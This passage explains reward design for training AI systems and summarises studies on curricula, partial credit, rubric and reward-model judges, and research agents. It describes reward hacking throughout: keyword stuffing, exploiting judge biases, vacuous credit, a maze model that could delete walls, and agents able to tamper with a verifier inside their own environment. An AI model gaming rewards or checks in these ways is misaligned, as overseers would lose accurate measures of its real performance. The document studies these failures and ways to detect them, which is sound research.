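The designer can also simplify the reward. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, divide the reward into two parts:

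reward = task reward + w × auxiliary reward

The auxiliary part covers how the agent should do the task, for instance with little effort. Suppose a robot runs two motors at half power and the effort penalty is the sum of the two settings, or 1 per step. If w is 1 and the task reward is at most 1, a robot that moves at random without achieving anything scores −1 per step, while one that stands still scores 0. The robot can therefore learn to stand still before it discovers the task.

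One curriculum trains the agent on the task reward alone and adds the auxiliary reward later. The switch happens automatically once the policy reliably chooses actions with high value by the agent's own estimates. The agent stores both versions of the reward with each step in its memory, so it can reuse its early experience after the switch.

Freitag and colleagues tested this curriculum on 15 simulated control tasks with two standard learning algorithms, and on a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The curriculum did as well as or better than training on the full reward in almost every case. Without it, some agents never learned tasks such as running and got most of their score from the auxiliary reward. The curriculum made no difference on tasks that agents couldn't learn even from the task reward alone. It also had little effect on balancing a pole,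 which is easiest with small movements anyway.

Most of the benefit came from the policy learned in the first stage. When the researchers reset the neural networks at the switch between stages, performance dropped substantially. Deleting the stored experience had little effect on the three control tasks they checked but considerably reduced performance on the mobile robot.

Simplifying the reward first also carries risks. In a 2024 version of the paper, Freitag and colleagues report that some successful policies got worse in the second stage and that the results depend heavily on the threshold for switching stages. They had not tested the method on real robots. They also cite a study of automated trucks in which a three-stage reward curriculum was largely ineffective.

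The mobile robot's task reward includes a bonus for progress along a planned path, which the paper describes as potential-based. But the formula, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), omits the discount factor γ, even though the agent discounts later rewards. The potentials therefore don't cancel exactly, and the bonus is no longer strictly guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The distortion is probably small next to the reward of 100 for arriving, but the omission shows how easily a designer can lose the guarantee.

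### Partial credit for software tasks

For software tasks, a verifier can often test several requirements separately, which gives another way to reward progress. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this to train a language model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal, where it types commands and reads the results. A task might be to find the faulty change among hundreds, repair it and prove that the repair works.

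Many of their 15,000 training tasks were too hard for the model to complete. With an all-or-nothing reward, an attempt that met most of the requirements scored zero, just like one that met none. They therefore used

reward = number of checks passed / 20

The median task has four checks and therefore five possible scores, so an attempt can provide up to 2.3 bits of information instead of one. The model still receives its score only at the end of the attempt. A second network learns to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt, and training uses these predictions to identify which actions helped.

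Yang and colleagues gave harder tasks more checks, so they calculate the reward on every task by dividing the number of checks passed by 20. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns a reward of 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. A half-finished hard task therefore earns more than a perfect solution to a typical task, which has four checks and earns only 0.2. The model can't exploit this because it can't choose its tasks, but tasks with many checks have more influence on training.

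The original model solved 43.8% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, none of which were used in training. It solved 49.4% after imitating successful attempts, and 64.0% after reinforcement learning with partial credit. In an earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward, reinforcement learning raised the original model's score only to 47.2%. That run also used different training tasks and a different starting point, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of partial credit.

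Partial credit was evidently not enough by itself. With the same tasks and reward, a model trained with GRPO, which has no second network, scored 51.7% at both checkpoints tested. The gains over the model trained only by imitation were also uneven, with success rising from 58% to 78% on medium-difficulty tasks but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones.

Partial credit can distort the goal because most software is useful only if all of it works. If a task has 20 independent checks worth 0.05 each, an agent that passes each check 95% of the time earns 0.95 on average but completes the whole task only 36% of the time. The last check earns no more than the first, even if the program doesn't run without it.

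The reward also encouraged persistence, whether or not it was useful. In experiments with a smaller model, attempts grew longer without limit as the model tried to pass more checks. The large model's attempts roughly doubled in length during training and then levelled off. On Terminal-Bench, the large model averaged 94 turns per task, three times as many as before reinforcement learning, and on some unsolved tasks it continued for hundreds of turns until time ran out.

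To prevent cheating, Yang and colleagues had another language model screen the training tasks for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts and weak checks. But the verifier runs in the environment the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering during a run.

### When partial credit adds little

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, compared rewards more directly. They trained a model to solve mazes by generating videos of a ball moving from start to goal. A program tracks the ball and compares its path with the best one.

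The exact-match reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The partial-credit reward is the share of the path that the ball completes before its first mistake. If the ball first goes wrong at the seventh step of a ten-step path, the reward is 0.6, whatever the ball does afterwards. A third term rewards the model for leaving the maze unchanged, because the model could otherwise clear the ball's path by removing walls partway through the video.

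The table shows the share of regular mazes that the model solved exactly.

| Training | Exact solutions |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 33.3% |
| Then a reward from a vision-language model | 11.1% |
| Then the exact-match reward | 58.3% |
| Then exact match with partial credit | 61.1% |
| Exact match with partial credit, but no imitation first | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues' results don't support their claims that the exact-match reward alone yields "limited improvement" and that most attempts earn nothing. Exact match alone achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from using exact match and partial credit together. The percentages fit a test set of 72 mazes, and if so, partial credit added two solved mazes. The model trained on exact match alone also scored slightly higher on the partial-credit measure, 79.3 to 78.6.

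The initial success rate probably explains why partial credit mattered so little. The model generated eight videos for each maze. If it solved each maze a third of the time, about 96% of these groups contained both a success and a failure, so even an all-or-nothing reward gave it something to learn from. The untrained model, by contrast, hardly ever took even the first steps correctly, so there was almost nothing to give partial credit for. Partial credit should help most when complete success is rare but some attempts get noticeably further than others, as seems to have been the case for many of the terminal tasks.

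The vision-language model made the results worse because it gave high scores to videos that only looked convincing. In one case it gave a perfect score to a video with obvious glitches, and its output described the video as free of glitches. Training with the programmed reward could also distort results. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the ball has to push boxes, the score for keeping the maze unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0% after training, even though the reward included a term for it.

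### Letting a language model write the reward

Writing a detailed reward takes time, and a language model can do some of this work. Eureka, a system from 2023, gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and prompted it to write several reward functions. It trained an agent on each and measured how well the agent did the task. It then gave GPT-4 the results, with a record of how each term of the reward had changed during training, and prompted it to write improved versions. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

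Eureka automates human designers' trial and error and can run into the same problems. Trying 16 rewards in each of five rounds takes 80 training runs, which is practical in a fast simulator but rarely with a real robot. Choosing the best of 80 also favours rewards that happen to suit one learning algorithm, or that score well because of a flaw in the measure of success. A person still has to supply that measure. For example, a language model can write a reward for each stage of spinning a pen because a program can check whether the pen spun.

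### Knowing what progress looks like

All these aids require someone to know in advance how to recognize success or progress. The corridor example uses the distance to the exit, the terminal tasks use a list of checks, and Eureka uses a measure of the final result. Hindsight replay requires the least, but a program must still detect which goal an attempt achieved, and learning to achieve one goal must help with achieving others.

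An obvious measure of progress in a kitchen is the number of things out of place, but a robot has to empty a cupboard to clean inside it. If the potential is minus the number of things out of place, the robot loses about 30 points by emptying a cupboard of 30 items and regains nearly all of them by putting the items back. If cleaning the cupboard was the best policy before this guidance was added, it still is, but the robot has to get through a long run of penalties to discover that. If the designer instead penalizes the robot for every minute that an item is out of place, the best policy may be to leave the cupboard dirty.

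Progress in research is even harder to measure, because a failed experiment may rule out an assumption that was blocking progress. A designer could reward the number of experiments completed or pages written, but an agent can increase both without getting closer to a discovery.

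## Training language models on open-ended tasks with judges and rubrics

Readers can often tell whether an essay is good, but developers can't write a program that checks this directly. To train a language model on essays, advice or conversation, they therefore use a second model in place of a reader. The second model scores each answer, and the score serves as the reward.

### Two ways to score an answer

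The model answers a prompt, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. The two main pipelines differ in how they score the answers.

A verifier can score a program by running tests on it, or a maths answer by comparing it with a reference answer. For maths, the developer prompts the model to mark its final answer. The verifier extracts the marked answer and gives a score of 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

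For an essay or a piece of advice, developers often use a reward model. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer then trains a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual method treats the difference between two scores as a prediction:

probability that a person prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂))

If two answers get equal scores, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer it. Once trained, the model can score new answers without human input.

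The other option is a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a judge, usually a large language model, scores an answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each prompt has its own rubric and each criterion has a weight. The reward is the total weight of the good criteria the answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

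Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for naming an alternative and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist. It also has a weight of −4 for the dangerous advice to stop taking the tablets, and an answer that avoids this advice earns 4 points. An answer that gives the explanation and mentions the pharmacist therefore scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14, or 0.79. A blank answer scores 4/14, or 0.29.

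A verifier is exact about what it checks, but it needs a reference answer or tests, and it ignores everything else about the answer. Reward models and rubrics can score answers to almost any request, but their scores contain errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several possible judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper to run, agreed on 83% for medical questions and 76% for science questions. Most of its errors were false positives. On the science questions, it wrongly gave credit on 20% of criteria and wrongly denied it on 4%. False positives are more dangerous in training because the model being trained can raise its reward by learning to trigger them.

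### Separating the reward from the prompts

Developers usually train with verifiers on maths and with reward models on conversation, so a simple comparison doesn't show whether the reward or the prompts made the difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same learning algorithm and 15 passes through the prompts.

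The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from the web (mostly on science) or chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the web questions, the verifier was a small model that compared the final answer with a reference answer.

The table shows two of the tests they used. MATH500 has 500 maths problems, and the score is the percentage the model solves. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests, and a judge compares each of the model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for answer length because judges tend to favour long answers.

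| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

The table has no row for chat prompts with a verifier because chat requests have no reference answers.

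The choice of prompts and reward hardly affected the maths scores. With 500 problems, differences of about two points could easily be chance. The model trained on chat did as well as the others even though only 4.4% of its prompts were about maths and it never received a reference answer. Verifier training on maths gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences may have learned something about correctness. It probably also helped that the original model could already solve most of the MATH500 problems, so it had little new mathematics to learn.

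The conversation scores depended on both the training prompts and the source of the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points when training on maths prompts, but 12.7 when training on web questions. Switching from maths to chat prompts while keeping the reward model added 26.9. Training with a reward model can improve conversation only if the answers being compared differ in ways that matter for conversation. Two correct solutions to a maths problem differ little, while two replies to a question about Hong Kong can differ in tone, detail and usefulness. A verifier would not reward those differences even if the prompts produced them. Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to solve this, since General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3.

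Verifier training still raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, nearly half the gain of the best run. This may be because the original model had never learned to respond to requests, and training with almost any sensible reward teaches this. Yin and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, fit that explanation. Verifier training on maths raised its score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while reward-model training on chat raised it to 35.1.

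A judge model produced all these conversation scores, and no people checked them. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the score of the model trained on maths with a verifier fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. The reward model and the judges may also share biases that people don't have.

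### Does open-ended quality take longer to learn?

Yin and colleagues also tested the models partway through training, so their results track a checkable skill and an open-ended one in the same model. The table shows the run on chat prompts. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Passes through the prompts | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
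| 1 | 77.2 | 20.1 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 77.0 | 82.3 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 45.1 |
| 15 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

After one pass, the model had made 74% of its eventual gain in maths but only 6% of its eventual gain in conversation. Both checkable scores had almost levelled off by the fifth pass, while the conversation score was still rising at the end. We would expect this if open-ended goals were slower to learn.

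However, the two scores are hard to compare directly, because the maths score could rise by only 7.6 points while the conversation score could rise by 56.9. Between the first and fifth passes, the conversation score rose by 34.5 points, more than four times the maths score's rise over the whole run. Maths answers are also marked right or wrong, whereas an AlpacaEval answer has to beat a fixed competitor's, so the model's answers can improve for some time before they start to win.

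The scores in the first row after training began are also hard to interpret. Programming answers are as checkable as maths answers, but the HumanEval score fell by 38 points before it recovered. Yin and colleagues attribute the scores after one pass mostly to how quickly each model learned the answer format. Those scores come from separate, shorter runs.

Two further comparisons in the same study weaken the case that models learn open-ended tasks slowly. In the first, the exact reward gave no visible early advantage on a maths test. After one pass, the model trained on maths with an exact verifier scored 75.6, while the model trained on chat with a reward model scored 77.2.

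The second compares runs with different numbers of chat prompts. With 1,000 prompts instead of 5,000, the model made 63% of the full run's gain in maths and 54% of its gain in conversation, a much smaller difference than after one pass. The shorter run also updated the model only 15 times instead of 60. The number of updates seems to have mattered more than the variety of prompts, because 3,000 prompts gave a conversation score of 46.4 after 30 updates and 5,000 gave 45.1 after 40.

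A fair comparison would need similar starting points on both tasks and a common scale, such as the number of updates needed to close half the gap to a skilled person. Yin and colleagues' curves show only that conversation kept improving for longer. The entire chat run still took only 3.3 hours on eight graphics processors, so a pretrained model can become much better at an open-ended task in an afternoon if something can score its answers.

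### Narrower versions of an open-ended goal

Several groups have tried to score open-ended tasks with some of a verifier's exactness. Each method makes scoring easier by leaving out part of the goal.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, proposes using checklists of criteria as the reward. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares a judge that scores with such a checklist to other rewards. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 open-ended prompts. The table shows the model's average score on five tests, four scored out of 100 and one out of 10.

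| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Imitation of reference answers | 26.7 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues' reward chain | 31.1 |

The rubric did no better than the reward model in this test, although a person can read and correct a rubric. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which made many mistakes by being too generous in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, so a stronger judge might have done better.

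The reward chain replaces the judge with simple programs. Before training, a language model reads up to three good reference answers to each prompt and picks out the key points and a few keywords for each. It also writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, one half of the reward comes from the style checks and the other from the keywords. The keyword score for each key point is

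length of the longest sequence of keywords that both answers contain in the same order / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the reference for a recipe has the keywords "boil, pasta, drain, sauce". An answer with "boil, drain, pasta, sauce" shares three of them in the right order and scores 3/4. An answer that gives the correct list twice contains eight keywords, so it scores only 4/8. When Jiang and colleagues instead used the percentage of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the model learned to write very long answers with as many keywords as possible, and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

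The method added only 0.7% to the time per training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model. But it doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, since "never drain the pasta" contains the same keywords as "drain the pasta". A good answer also scores badly if it takes a different approach from all the references. The method therefore suits recipes and explanations better than poems, for which a close match to the reference may be a fault.

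Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, keep more of the goal by recording different kinds of failure separately. They trained a model with 124 billion parameters to write small web applications, such as games and tools. They argue that scoring should distinguish whether an application is valid, whether it does what the user wanted and how well it presents the result. An application gets no reward if its format or code is invalid and 0.1 if the code is valid but wouldn't run. If it would run, the reward depends on how many requirements in a rubric it breaks, and how badly:

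reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − total penalty)

Two faults with penalties of 0.3 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.68. The environment also traces each fault to the code that probably caused it. If the application scored below its group's average, training gives that code up to three times the usual weight, so the feedback shows where the model went wrong as well as how well it did.

| Training | Pass rate on MiniAppBench |
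|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.9% |
| Then an all-or-nothing reward | 27.0% |
| Then the graded reward | 33.0% |
| Then the graded reward, with faults located | 41.3% |

The all-or-nothing reward produced almost no improvement, probably because few attempts met every requirement. Partial credit helped, as it seems to have done for terminal tasks, but locating the faults helped more. The gains were uneven, and the pass rate for tools fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

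This method removes much of the vagueness in the user's request by having a language model first expand it and settle unclear points with "minimal, testable defaults". The learner receives the expanded request, so the rubric doesn't test it on hidden requirements. But a person who asks for "a budget planner" may not want the one the defaults describe. The environment also assesses the application by analysing its code, and the reward formula has no separate term for presentation. Even so, the trained model's score rose by 4.5 points on ArtifactsBench, a separate test of visual and interactive applications.

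Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a verifier could score. They collected about 20,000 prompts, each with two answers, one labelled as better. The model reads both answers, reasons about them and chooses A or B, and the verifier checks that choice against the label.

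A 14-billion-parameter model that already wrote out its reasoning averaged 40.8 on seven tests after this training, compared with 37.5 after ordinary training with a reward model. But the two runs used different prompts. With the same prompts, the gain shrank from 3.3 points to 1.8. For a model without built-in reasoning, the gain was only 0.5 points.

After the conversion to multiple choice, the model practises judging answers rather than writing them. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only this way, its written answers became very short, so they had to keep a small amount of reward-model training. The verifier checks without error whether the model chose the labelled answer, but this exactness has limited value because the label records a preference that may be wrong, and a model that guesses will be right half the time.

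### When the score rises and the quality falls

A learned score can be a good guide early in training but a bad one later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by training against one reward model and measuring the results with another, which they treated as the true standard. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their finding: optimising the first model's score beyond a certain point lowers the second model's score. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking.

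*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores average out over many answers, but consistent biases don't. Known biases include a preference for long answers, for flattery and for answers that contain claims of their own correctness. Suppose an answer's true quality is 6 − (w − 3)², where w is its length in hundreds of words, and the judge's bias adds 4 points for every hundred words. The judge then gives its highest score to a 500-word answer, whose true quality is 2, although a 300-word answer would have a true quality of 6.

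| Length | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2 | 6 |
| 300 words | 6 | 18 |
| 500 words | 2 | 22 |

Training on the judge's score improves the answers until they reach 300 words. Beyond that length, it makes them worse, and the highest-scoring answer is no better than the 100-word one.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). After every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three of the stronger models rejected.

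| Training judge | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of the new credits only, so they don't mean most of an answer's score was false. The rise may also overstate how much the model learned to exploit the judge, because once real improvement slows, a larger share of the new credits will come from the judge's random mistakes, even if the model has found no new ways to exploit it.

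Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations, suggest that the harm was real. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern under the weak judge.

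The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common was to give credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. Judges also credited claims that the answer had only implied, or accepted an answer because it was on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another mistake, which it calls vacuous credit, where a judge rewards empty assurances and general safety advice even though the required content is missing. In the ibuprofen example, an answer could earn points by promising to explain the risks without ever explaining them.

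A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, models that scored answers against the rubric preferred the trained model, while models that judged the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many of the criteria reward an answer for mentioning something. If the rubric doesn't penalise false or pointless additions, a longer answer can earn more points with little risk of losing any.

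Researchers are trying to fix this both before and during training. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It also scores answers with a second, stronger judge every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's scores, but it couldn't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fell, so a widening gap between them is a useful warning. This check depends on having a better judge than the one used for training.

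Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They gave the learner the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. These answers become more likely as the model absorbs what the rubric requires. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the stronger models' scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

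### Research that only specialists can judge

For some tasks, the only reliable judges may be people who have spent months on the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such tasks, the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

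The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own. They tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was run on one of the questions and failed in much the same way.

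The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. It also tested what finished models can do, not how fast a model could learn to do research. Still, it shows which research skills the agents lacked. An agent gets quick feedback on its engineering because software either runs or crashes, but no test shows that an idea deserves another week of work.

Kirgis and colleagues did find a possible source of such a signal. The agents regularly submitted their drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review program rejected every draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its criticisms often matched those the human experts made later. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their claims. If the AI reviews are reliable, developers could use them as a reward to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether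 the review program would accept a good one.

Practice would be expensive even with a reliable reviewer. At six days per attempt, a thousand attempts would take more than 16 years if run one after another. Running them in parallel would save time, but at $1,000 of model use each, they would cost $1 million, not including the experiments. Checking the reviewer against human experts would add to the cost, because a specialist can take days to grade a single paper properly.
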